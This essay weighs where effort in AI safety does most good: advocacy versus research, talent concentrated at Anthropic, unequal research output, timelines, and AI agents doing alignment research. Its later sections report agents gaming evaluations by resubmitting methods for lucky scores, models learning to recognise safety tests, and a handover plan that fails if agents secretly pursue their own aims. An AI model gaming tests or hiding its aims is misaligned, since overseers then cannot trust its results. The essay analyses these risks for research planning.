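AI governance has fewer advocates than researchers. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran an advocacy group in Washington, estimated in 2025 that the field in America had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers but only 55.75 advocates. He suspected that the true imbalance was larger, because many researchers in Britain also work on American questions. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) uses his figures to argue that there should be at least as many advocates as researchers. Its author runs CeSIA, a French think tank that does this kind of advocacy, and tells readers to discount the argument for that reason.

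Advocacy matters for alignment because companies don't use all the methods they already have. The post quotes Shlegeris, who once thought that solving misalignment required a brilliant insight. He now believes that about 40 measures, none of which seems very hard, would probably remove much of the problem, but that companies have less time for them, and are less willing to adopt them, than he had thought. The CeSIA director doesn't claim that such measures would be enough for superintelligence. If Shlegeris is right about nearer-term systems, someone who gets a company or legislature to require five of the measures might do more good than someone who invents a new one.

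Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. According to the post, one of 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation on AI mentioned "takeover". A commenter had a language model read the submissions and found that 108 (7%) raised loss of control or a similar concern. The director agreed that the search term had been too narrow, but maintained that fewer than 1% discussed existential risk as such.

Dickens, who doesn't have a background in policy, also concluded that advocacy is more neglected than research. The summary of his report, which the think tank Rethink Priorities prepared, suggests funding for putting safety ideas into practice is less than a tenth of research funding. BlueDot's *AI safety needs more public-facing advocacy* bases its conclusion on conversations with about 30 people in AI safety, mainly in Britain, some of whom worked for campaign groups.

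The usual objection is that clumsy advocacy can backfire. Dickens answers that nobody can pass a law without advocating for it, so someone has to take the risk eventually. His review of research on protests found that peaceful ones increased public support, though he had no direct evidence about milder kinds of advocacy. He thinks much past AI advocacy backfired by stressing the technology's importance, which encouraged people to build it, and he would have advocates stress the danger instead. But James Miller's model, in which two countries race because each hopes to win, suggests that some leaders could hear about the danger and still race.

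Where an advocate lives also matters. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that American policy jobs usually require living in or near Washington, and European ones in or near Brussels. Some government posts also require citizenship or a security clearance, so an excellent candidate in London may be unable to fill a vacancy in Washington. The CeSIA director guesses that perhaps five people in France meet policymakers and journalists about these risks. He also says that one person, working alone for the campaign group ControlAI, formed a cross-party group of Canadian MPs and prompted parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. One more advocate in either country would be a large addition.

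These counts all predate September 2026, when American lawmakers suddenly wanted meetings. The number of advocates has probably grown since then, but so has the number of people who want to talk to them. The lawmakers asked basic questions, so at least some of the demand was for people who could explain the problem.

A treaty to pause frontier AI would also need verification, so that countries could check that others are complying. Dickens would like more work on the infrastructure and operations needed to enforce a pause. The CeSIA director thinks basic methods are already good enough to start with, but political will is missing. Neither says how many people are working on verification. Designing the checks takes engineers and negotiating them takes diplomats, and their skills are so different that having extra people in one group does little to relieve a shortage in the other.

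### How much talent has Anthropic absorbed?

The technical field may be crowded mainly at Anthropic. In April 2026, *Have we already lost?* claimed that the company had become "clearly a majority consumer" of AI safety talent, weighted by skill, up from the largest consumer in 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's commitment to safety appeared to have drawn some top engineers, including Jan Leike, who accused OpenAI of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety when he left.

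The post's author wrote it very quickly and gave no figures for this claim. McAleese's 2025 table listed 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic and 580 elsewhere. For those 40 to outweigh the rest, each would have to count for more than 14 of the others. The table probably undercounts company staff. If Anthropic had 200, each would have to count for about three, which is easier to believe. Including the academics McAleese left out would raise that number again. On the other hand, Anthropic has since begun moving well over 100 employees into alignment, security and related work. Anthropic may have a majority of the technical talent, but nobody has shown it. One reader suggested that the post might instead mean that only Anthropic and its close partners can still affect the outcome. Someone replied that this was false for governance, policy and public awareness but pretty plausible for technical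 work.

Concentration isn't necessarily bad. As another commenter pointed out, many of the most worrying behaviours don't occur in small models, so outsiders without access to frontier models find them hard to study. Companies also publish late or not at all, so an outsider can spend months rediscovering something a company already knows. But the post warns that Anthropic might be wrong about a key question, reason its way towards profit or status, or fail to make good use of its next hire. In any of those cases, much of the field's best talent would be in the wrong place at once. Anthropic's shares are also expected to fund much of the next wave of philanthropy, which could add to the problem.

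A researcher who would be one of hundreds at Anthropic might add more at an independent group, if she can get the access she needs. She could still do neglected work at Anthropic. When a reader suggested that someone could think about illegible problems and then take a job there to explain them to colleagues, Dai agreed and hoped that Carlsmith would do so. But Anthropic's employees can't serve as the external auditors that the company promised to hire under the White House accord.

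## How much does the quality of the individual matter?

If Anthropic does employ most of the field's technical talent, a few people there must count for far more than the average researcher. The second reply to the argument from elite attention depends on a similar belief, that a good researcher stays valuable in a crowded field because nobody else can do what she does. Research output is very unequal, but it is less clear how much of the inequality comes from ability, or whether anyone can recognise that ability early enough to act on it.

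### How unequal is output?

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted how many papers individual chemists and physicists had published. The number of authors with n papers was roughly the number with one paper divided by n², so for every 100 authors with one paper, about 25 had two, 11 had three and one had ten. Statisticians call a distribution like this heavy-tailed, because a few people far above the norm account for a large share of the total.

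Suppose that a field follows Lotka's law exactly and that nobody in it publishes more than 100 papers:

| Papers per author | Share of authors | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 19% |
| 2 to 6 | 30% | 28% |
| 7 to 100 | 9% | 53% |

The most prolific tenth of authors write 55% of the papers. The average author writes 3.2 papers, though most authors write only one. The top tenth's share depends on the invented limit on papers per author. It would be 44% with a limit of 30 and 68% with a limit of 1,000.

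Max Daniel and Benjamin Todd, in *How much does performance differ between people?*, reviewed evidence from many occupations. The top 1% produced anything from about 4% of the total to over 80%:

| Measure | Share of the total from the top 1% |
|---|---|
| Value of start-ups funded by the investor Y Combinator | over 80% |
| Weeks on the New York Times fiction bestseller list, among authors with at least six | 46% |
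| Citations over a physicist's career | 7% |
| Papers over a physicist's career | 4% |
| Output in jobs such as cook | 3.7% |

The physicists look much more equal than Lotka's authors, whose top 1% would write 19% of the papers in the example above. This is because the physics figures cover only people who kept publishing for at least 20 years, whereas many authors with a single paper leave research after their doctorate. Some of the spread in Lotka's law therefore comes from some people leaving research early.

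### Success and ability

All these figures measure results, which can differ far more than the people who produce them. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), Todd's summary of the review, gives the example of a lottery, where the winnings are extremely unequal even though every ticket had the same chance.

The top 1% of bestselling authors stay on the New York Times list more than 25 times as long as the median author on it. One commenter on the review suspected that these authors and their marketing teams are only a little more talented, but the winner takes most of the sales. The commenter thought citations worked the same way, since researchers tend to cite the best-known paper even if the next best is nearly as good. Another commenter doubted that a funder should pay much more for the most-cited scientist, because the runner-up's work is probably not much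 worse.

For science, Daniel and Todd relied mainly on a model of 2,887 physicists' careers. It treats the citations to each paper as the product of the physicist's ability and luck. Luck explains most of the difference between single papers, but it tends to average out over a career. A physicist at the 99th percentile for career citations had 7.5 times as many as the median physicist. The same ratio for ability was only 2.9, and even that may be too high, because the model estimates ability from citations, which fame can inflate.

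80,000 Hours' estimate that top performers often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median looks high for science, if citations are a fair measure of impact. In the model, even a physicist at the 99.99th percentile has only about 25 times the median number of citations. Impact in alignment could be more unequal than citations in physics, but nobody has measured how unequal it is.

Small differences in ability can lead to large differences in results when a project has many steps that all have to go right. Someone with a 95% chance of getting each of 20 steps right will complete 36% of such projects, while someone with a 90% chance will complete 12%. However, multiplying abilities doesn't always produce a heavy tail. A reader of the review simulated people whose output was the product of two traits, each as widely spread as IQ scores, and found that the top 1% produced just 1.6% of the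 total.

Daniel and Todd still guessed that large, partly predictable differences are common in complex work. But they finished the review slightly less confident of this than they began, and thought many arguments for it were too hasty.

### When a star dies

A researcher can also be valuable because of what colleagues learn from her. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied what happened to the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active, so nobody could have prepared for the deaths. They compared these co-authors, all on the faculties of American medical schools, with similar co-authors of eminent scientists who had not died.

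The co-authors' output, adjusted for journal quality, fell by 5% to 8% and didn't recover. The average star had 47 such co-authors, so their combined loss about equaled the entire output of two to four co-authors.

Azoulay and colleagues then looked for the reason. The co-authors whose research topics were closest to the star's lost the most, 12.2%. Losses were also larger when the star's work had been highly cited, but not when the star had been especially well funded. They were no larger when the star had recently helped decide who received grants, as they should have been if stars had mattered mainly for their connections. These results suggest that the co-authors lost a source of ideas, though the data can't rule out some other kinds of influence, such as a star's standing with journal editors.

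This is good evidence that some people are hard to replace, and counting only an outstanding alignment researcher's own papers would miss part of her value. But the stars came from roughly the top 5% of their profession, and nobody ran the same test on the deaths of ordinary colleagues. The study also measured only co-authors' losses. Outsiders often moved into a star's subject after the star died, so the field as a whole may have lost less.

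### Can anyone tell in advance?

A funder can favour the best researchers only if it can recognise them. At the US National Institutes of Health, panels of scientists score research proposals on a percentile scale where 0 is best. In 2015 two economists compared the scores of 137,215 funded grants with what the grants produced. A score about ten points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer papers, even among applicants with similar publication records, experience and institutions, so the panels had evidently noticed something that the applicants' CVs didn't show.

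Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed 102,740 of these grants, all with scores of 20 or better. They chose this cutoff because the agency now seldom funds anything worse. Within that range, the score accounted for only about 1% of the variation in productivity. If you picked one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score about 54% of the time, hardly more often than by chance. Of the grants with a score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

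The two analyses are compatible. Grants with better scores do better on average, but individual grants vary so much that a score poorly predicts how any one of them will do. Scores also look less useful once the weak proposals have been screened out. Fang and colleagues agree that reviewers can pick out the very best proposals, those with scores of 2 or better, but suggest that reviewers could save time by identifying only the top 20%, and that the agency could then choose among all of those by lottery.

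A Canadian service that rates inventions has a similar record, according to comments on Daniel and Todd's review. Of the inventions with its highest rating, 55% succeeded commercially, while none with its lowest rating did. But it could hardly distinguish between inventions just below the top.

A person's past performance also helps to predict their later work. Each extra point at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils, is associated with 4.5% more citations later in life, so ten extra points are associated with about 55% more. The physicists' early papers also helped to predict who would win a Nobel Prize. But the model uses the citations a paper receives over ten years, so it couldn't assess the first six years of a researcher who starts in 2027 until 2043, which may be too late for alignment.

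### Who gets into alignment, and who is missing

MATS, the training programme, has to choose between people who have published little or nothing. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to Ryan Kidd, its co-executive director, in the discussion of his post *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). MATS also accepted every would-be mentor in 2022 but only 27% for its winter 2026 programme, so a lack of volunteers doesn't fully explain the shortage of mentors.

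A low acceptance rate doesn't prove that the people who get in are exceptional. Suppose applicants' ability follows a bell curve. If the selectors' scores account for a quarter of the variation in ability, the top 4.3% will be about 1.1 standard deviations better than the average applicant. If the scores account for only 1%, as they did among the good health proposals, the advantage is just 0.2 standard deviations, and the rejected applicants would include many people as good as those who got in.

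Kidd thinks the field undervalues people who start organisations or build training programmes. Applications to mentor at MATS grow by about 50% a year, but he estimates that the number of working researchers grows by only 25%. He suspects that people who worry about catastrophe tend to be cautious and drawn to theory, which makes them less likely to start organisations. He admits that his claims lack evidence and that, as a founder, he has a conflict of interest.

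In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Kidd sorts people into three types. "Connectors" define new research agendas and often found organisations, "iterators" develop an agenda through experiments, and "amplifiers" help research teams grow. Employers have mostly wanted iterators, but this is changing as their organisations grow and AI coding tools make engineering easier. Many organisations are hiring, but Kidd says it is still hard to get in, and MATS in practice expects applicants to have already produced some research.

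The rarest of these skills is probably the judgement to choose a good research question, which a connector needs most. It is also hard to test, because a poor agenda can take years to fail. An organisation could easily replace someone with an excellent coding score, but may search for a long time for someone who can decide what the coders should work on.

Founders can also do a lot of harm. One critic of the post pointed out that the most obvious founders to come out of AI safety are those of Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind. Kidd replied with a list of nonprofits and other groups, and said he knew of about 150 organisations that promote AI safety. The critic feared that many new founders would end up selling training environments to the AI companies. If a few people do most of a field's good, a few others may do most of its harm, and it isn't always obvious beforehand which a founder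 will do.

### Skill and motive

The same critic thought the quality of the median MATS participant had fallen steadily over the last few cohorts. The critic claimed that half the participants couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence by the time they finished the programme. Kidd called this incorrect and said that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores had all improved. The critic answered that mentors might simply be giving higher marks for machine learning skill. Another commenter complained that MATS had dropped nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems of alignment.

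Part of this dispute is about what counts as quality. Two equally skilled engineers might be asked to reduce how often a model fails a safety test. One trains the model until it passes. The other suspects that the model has learned to recognise the test, so she spends a month looking for failures elsewhere and finds some. The first engineer looks more successful judging by the test results, but the second has done more to prevent a catastrophe.

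Motive can make someone harder to replace. Companies would pay for visible improvements anyway, but a person who worries about catastrophic risk is more likely to do the work that a company would skip. As alignment attracts more people, it will also attract more who mainly want a prestigious job, and programmes that select for test scores won't distinguish them from people who worry about the risk. According to one comment on Kidd's post, Anthropic has trouble finding talented people who also share its mission, and it prefers such people, particularly for its safety teams.

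But concern about AI can also bias a researcher. According to a paper quoted in Transformer, people who fear "rogue" AI may read too much into a model's behaviour, especially in a small community whose members share the same expectations. Personal connections also affect hiring. Alex Altair, who recently vetted applicants for his research team, told Transformer that choosing someone he already knows is "just so much easier". A field that hires people because they share its concern could therefore turn away a sceptical outsider who would have caught its mistakes.

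Motive can't replace skill either. If the second engineer had been unable to design a better test, her suspicion would have achieved nothing. A committed beginner may still do more good than an indifferent expert, but only on work the beginner can do.

### The awkward consequence

If a few people produce most of the value, most people produce less than the average. In the Lotka's law example, people outside the top tenth average 1.6 papers, half the overall average. The earlier estimate that ten years of one person's work is equivalent to saving 58,000 lives assumed that all researchers were equally good. If value were instead proportional to the number of papers in the Lotka example, the figure would be about 18,000 lives for someone who wrote one paper and 320,000 for the average member of the top tenth.

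The same inequality makes most people easier to replace. Without a limit on the number of papers, Lotka's law implies that the most prolific author writes about twice as many as the second. The tenth writes only 10% more than the eleventh, and the hundredth 1% more than the hundred-and-first. So the claim that a good researcher has no real substitute may be true of someone at the very top, but for the hundredth-best there is a near-equal next in line. (Someone with a rare combination of skills can still be hard to replace, because no single ranking describes her.)

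A newcomer who has no idea where she will rank should expect to contribute the mean amount rather than the median, because she has a small chance of reaching the top tenth, where she would contribute a great deal. She should lower her estimate if she has evidence that she is unlikely to get there, such as several failed attempts at research. One rejection by a programme that turns away more than nine in ten applicants is weak evidence.

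The harder it is to predict how much people will contribute, the closer everyone's expected contribution is to the average. Better prediction would make the reply more convincing for people with outstanding records and less so for everyone else. Evidence from science shows that selectors can identify some very strong and very weak candidates, but most people deciding whether to work on alignment are probably neither.

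It is also uncertain whether newcomers are as able as the people already in the field. The most talented people may have joined first, or they may not have joined early because hardly anyone had heard of the field. Kidd takes the second view, arguing that most smart people still work on something else. If he is right, the field could grow a lot without lowering its standards.

### Personal fit and comparative advantage

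Someone choosing a career will find it more useful to compare how well she would do in the jobs open to her than to know her rank among all possible researchers. 80,000 Hours advises people in fields like science to consider switching paths even for a small improvement in fit. It suggests that moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could make someone's expected output several times higher.

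The physicists' careers suggest a smaller gain. Physicists at the 90th percentile received about one and a half times as many citations as those at the 80th, and some of that difference was luck. Still, a 50% increase is valuable. If returns are logarithmic, it would fully offset 50% growth in the field.

Being good at a job isn't always a reason to take it, because someone else may need to do another. Suppose that an institute has to fill one research post and one management post, and that Leah and Sam would do the following amounts of good in each:

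| | As researcher | As manager |
|---|---|---|
| Leah | 10 | 8 |
| Sam | 9 | 2 |

Leah is better than Sam at both jobs, but together they will do 17 units of good if she becomes the manager and only 12 if she takes the research post. Economists would say that Leah has a comparative advantage in management. Sam should do the research even though he is the weaker researcher, because the institute loses little by having him do it.

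This is why an able researcher may be right to stop doing research when managers or founders are scarce. Kidd trained as a quantum physicist before he turned to building MATS, according to BlueDot Stories' *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*. His critic thinks MATS is harder to steer because almost nobody on its staff is a great researcher. If so, a manager in alignment needs some research judgement too, and Sam could not take over from Leah just by learning to run meetings.

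## Does it matter when the work is done, and will AI systems do it instead?

Leah's work as a manager could take years to produce results, because she has to hire and train people first, while Sam's experiments could be useful within months. If dangerous AI systems are about to arrive, most of her advantage over him disappears. The value of any job in alignment depends on how much time is left and how much work other people and AI systems will do in that time.

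### Preparing for an early deadline

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that, other things being equal, people should work early and prioritize risks that might come early. Nobody knows when a risk will arrive, extra work has diminishing returns, and more people will probably join later. If advanced AI comes soon, only people already working will have had time to help, but if it comes late, their work will be a small part of a much larger total.

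His model compares a little extra work aimed at AI that arrives "soon", within 20 years, with the same amount aimed at AI that arrives "later", in the 50 years after that:

value of soon ÷ value of later = (p soon ÷ p later) × (n soon ÷ n later) × (r later ÷ r soon)

Here p is the probability that AI arrives in that period, n is how relevant today's work will turn out to be, and r is the total effort the problem will have received by the deadline. The formula divides by r because, with logarithmic returns, extra work adds less to a larger total.

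Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. Their medians give:

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

They thought AI was less than a quarter as likely to come soon as later. But they expected work on the soon scenario to be one and a half times as relevant, because people see nearer events more clearly, and they expected the later scenario to receive ten times as much effort. They therefore estimated that extra work on the soon scenario was about three times as valuable as extra work on the later one.

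Five people's estimates of the ratio of efforts ranged from 1.4 to 30, which alone would move the answer from about 0.5 to 10. The model also assumes that work done today attracts no further work. Cotton-Barratt built a second model for the opposite extreme, in which effort grows exponentially and someone who adds 1% to the total today leaves it 1% higher for good. The deadline then no longer matters, but the amount of work each problem has already received does. His colleagues' median guess was that the later scenario had already received three times as much work as the soon one, so the same extra work would be three times as large a percentage increase for the soon scenario. That didn't quite make up for the soon scenario's lower probability, and the ratio became 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which favours the later scenario. He expected the truth to lie between the two models, and concluded that neither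 scenario was valuable enough to justify ignoring the other.

He also suspected that people avoid early scenarios because they hate looking silly. Someone who spends 20 years preparing for an event with a 1% chance of happening will probably seem to have wasted those years, even if preparing was the right decision.

### What to do early and what to leave until later

The philosopher Toby Ord, Cotton-Barratt's colleague at Oxford, had asked in 2014 which kinds of work should come first. He described five effects:

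- Nearsightedness favours late work. Research done decades ahead may address the wrong risk, or solve a problem that mainstream researchers would have solved anyway.
- Course setting favours early work. A field that is heading in the wrong direction wastes less if it turns sooner.
- Self-improvement also favours early work, because a person who learns a skill, or an organisation that becomes more efficient, has longer to benefit.
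- Growth does too. Money has longer to earn a return, and recruits have longer to recruit others. Ord thought that an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work.
- Serial depth favours an early start on research whose stages have to follow one another, as the floors of a skyscraper do. Ord was least certain of this effect.

He thought research on a specific risk might be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as later, while growth and course setting might be worth ten times as much. He advised concentrating on growth, self-improvement and course setting for a decade, then turning to specific research. He later added Cotton-Barratt's argument to the essay as a major reason to do some of that research early.

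That decade is now over. In 2014 Ord relied on a survey in which the median expert gave roughly human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040. His own median date for transformative AI, a more demanding threshold, is now 2038. The date has hardly moved, but less than half the time is left, so his reasoning now favours more direct research than it did in 2014.

People disagree about whether the field grew enough in the meantime. The essay first appeared with the Global Priorities Project, and the Effective Altruism Forum featured it again twelve years later. One reader then thought that people and money had repeatedly been drawn away from projects that were good at producing growth. Another replied that people who expect AI soon have too much influence on the discussion.

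### Starting in late 2026

In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord argues that everyone should be very unsure when transformative AI will arrive, because experts disagree so much. He defines transformative AI as systems that could take over the world if they were misaligned and that double the rate of scientific progress. He gives an 80% chance that it will take between 3 and 100 years, and about a 20% chance that it will arrive within five.

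These figures can go into Cotton-Barratt's first model. Suppose that there is a 20% chance of a deadline in five years and an 80% chance of one in fifteen. The field has 5,000 researcher-years behind it and 600 people, and grows by 21% a year. It will then have done about 9,550 researcher-years of work by the early deadline and 52,000 by the late one. If today's work is equally relevant to both:

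(20% ÷ 80%) × (52,000 ÷ 9,550) = 1.4

Work aimed at the early deadline is somewhat more valuable, although the late one is four times as likely.

Growing attention makes this difference larger. If the field grew by 40% a year instead of 21%, a researcher-year would lose 17% of its value if the deadline came in five years, but 78% if it came in fifteen. Someone who expects transformative AI soon has much less reason to worry that newcomers will do her work, because most of them will arrive too late.

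A student might have to choose between joining a research team now and spending five years on a doctorate first. The chances of being pivotal below use the same invented limits as before on how much work alignment needs (1,000 to 1,000,000 researcher-years), and assume that she does nothing useful during the doctorate:

| Plan | Deadline in 5 years | Deadline in 15 years | Expected chance |
|---|---|---|---|
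| Start now | 1 in 13,200 | 1 in 23,900 | 1 in 20,600 |
| Doctorate, then twice as productive | 0 | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 22,400 |
| Doctorate, then three times as productive | 0 | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 15,000 |

The doctorate is worth it if it makes her about 2.2 times as productive. Real doctoral students publish research before they finish, so the true threshold is lower. But the technology may change enough over fifteen years to make her speciality obsolete, a problem Ord calls nearsightedness. He points out that large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote the essay.

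Ord used to think it was too late to write another book, because a book takes about five years to have an impact. But he estimates that the risk of being too late reduces a book's expected value by only a fifth. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an impact, it will still be the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines. Doing direct safety work now also has an advantage, because the field is probably more neglected than it will be later.

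In July 2026 he told Wiblin that people should specialise, with some preparing for an early arrival and others for a late one. He thinks governments still give too little weight to an early arrival, but he worries that people in AI safety may be betting on it too heavily.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, suggests that experienced researchers who can start immediately may do the most good if AI research is fully automated by about 2027, because there would be no time to train anyone else. Funders may do more good if automation comes around 2035, since new organisations take years to absorb large sums. Forethought also expects governments and other institutions to do more about the risk on their own if they have longer to prepare. So the claim that alignment will be solved without any one person's help is more plausible under long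 timelines, though Forethought treats this only as a tendency.

### What can AI researchers already do?

The totals so far include only human labour. AI systems could add more than all the graduates, mathematicians and company engineers combined. Forethought notes that once an AI system can do a job, an employer can run as many equally skilled copies as it can pay for, without having to recruit them.

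The most direct evidence comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to correct in smaller models, including deception, compliance with harmful requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour and received the model's scores on three to five public tests. It could then read the other agents' results and try again. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or train on the tests, and a method was disqualified if it made the small model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

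The agents improved all ten. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. 28 researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, had up to eight hours each to propose a method for one of seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Five agents working that long at $4 an hour each cost about $128, not counting the computing power for training, while a researcher's eight hours cost $1,200.

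The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. In its summary, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, while human ideas closed 20%, but the second figure is the average of six people's ideas. The best human idea did much better, and Claude's best method beat it by only 20%. Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Chen and colleagues think the result supports a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents find promising methods, and people refine them.

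The researchers also gave some agents a human idea to start from, and this did not improve the results. However, every agent could read the existing literature. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods built on one published technique. In a single trial without the literature review, the agents closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%. So the agents needed less direction from the study's researchers than one might expect, but they still relied on earlier published research.

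In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, on less well-defined work. They took the questions behind two unpublished conference papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when a model's data have changed. An agent had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question, and the researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the results.

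Both reviewers rejected the agent's paper, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas within the first ten hours, after weak tests on small datasets. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents added caveats instead of changing direction. They also left more than half of their budget unspent.

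Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written what they were judging. A repeat of one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, so the problem probably isn't specific to Claude. But nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, and the agents didn't. The judgement that agents lacked in mid-2026 could improve in the same way. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models.

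The companies' own figures measure engineering more than judgement. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that AI systems could reproduce about 20% of the published results in one benchmark in 2024 and nearly all of them fifteen months later. OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, though Kirgis and colleagues noticed that the 81-page system card doesn't mention this. No outsider has checked the 80% figure, and a company that writes 80% of its code with AI isn't necessarily doing five times as much research.

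### Mistakes that nobody notices

The faults in the August study had public tests, so an agent could see whether its method had worked. Many alignment questions have no such test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls these "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". These tasks have no clear standard of success, and people's judgement of the answers is systematically flawed. One example is deciding whether good behaviour in an experiment means that a much more capable model would be safe to release.

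Human researchers make mistakes on such tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI system's mistakes to be harder to catch. Developers train the system to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be ones people overlook. The system may also make errors that no person would. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model that it is being tested.

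Agents with the same training may also make the same mistake many times. Suppose ten studies each find a model safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about 1 in 10 million. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and they would all be wrong if it were false, the chance is at least 1 in 20. A thousand more studies by the same agents would not reduce that chance, but they could make people more confident without making the model any safer.

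Chen and colleagues also found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the methods reported in the paper came from these attempts, but Chen and colleagues warn that a more determined agent could manipulate the evaluation itself.

### Replacement or assistance?

If AI agents do the same work as people, they lower the value of one more person's contribution just as any other newcomers would. If they do only part of the work, they can raise the value of the rest. This has already happened in software at Anthropic, where human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more code.

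Suppose again that the field has already done 5,000 researcher-years of work and that 600 people will work for ten more years, for a total of 11,000. AI could raise this total to 35,000 in two ways. Agents might do everything people do and add 24,000 researcher-years. Or they might do only the engineering, which used to take four-fifths of each researcher's time. People could then spend all their time choosing questions and checking results, and each would complete five times as much research.

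| | Total work by the deadline | Work added by one more person-year | Value compared with no AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI labour | 11,000 | 1 | 100% |
| Agents do everything | 35,000 | 1 | 31% |
| Agents do only the engineering | 35,000 | 5 | 157% |

One more person completes five times as much in the last case, but diminishing returns cancel most of the gain.

Each case could be true of a different part of alignment. For faults with good public tests, the August study suggests that agents may soon do most of the work, perhaps including choosing the method. Agents have shown much less ability to decide which questions are worth asking. Ord told Wiblin that even in mathematics, where AI systems have found important proofs, it isn't clear that they can identify interesting questions. Automation would therefore add work on the measurable problems that already attract most people, but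 not on those that Wei Dai calls illegible. It could also lead to earlier releases if leaders wait only for the measurable problems to be solved.

The two cases could also follow one another. A researcher who is good at checking results might become more valuable for a few years, then much less valuable once agents can check them reliably. The Decoder describes a scenario in which people keep setting the direction while a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more. Anthropic believes it is on this path, but also considers a scenario in which AI systems take over the whole process.

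Whichever tasks AI agents take over, a year of ordinary research done before automation adds 1 to an eventual total of 35,000, so it is worth 31% of what it would be worth without the agents. For example, someone who spends 2027 finding a better way to train sycophancy out of small models may save a team of agents only an afternoon's work.

Work that improves what the agents do later is different, because even a small improvement applies to all of their labour. If a new test or a better way of checking results made 24,000 researcher-years of AI labour just 0.1% more productive, it would add the equivalent of 24 researcher-years. This is Ord's self-improvement effect applied to the agents. Chen and colleagues found that training against a single test did not produce methods that worked more generally, so agents need several good tests for each fault, and they may have none for rare or newly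 discovered faults.

Early work also matters more if the AI labour might not arrive in time. Agents that can do most alignment research could probably also speed up the development of more capable systems, which would leave little time to make those systems safe. If agents are equally likely to supply the full 24,000 researcher-years or nothing useful before the deadline, a year of ordinary research today keeps 66% of its value instead of 31%.

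People will also have to decide when to trust the agents. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of AI research agents helps to show that the next is safe, until people hand over most of the work. The plan fails if the first generation is secretly pursuing its own aims, and the main evidence that agents are trustworthy can't come from the agents themselves. People have to research that question before the handover, and later AI labour can't replace their work.

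Bowkis and colleagues expect that after the handover, human researchers will work rather like a funding body, judging results and deciding which projects continue. Sam's skill at running experiments would then be worth little, and he would need the kind of judgement Leah uses as a manager. But he would have to judge arguments he might not be able to follow, made by AI agents whose training rewarded them for being convincing.
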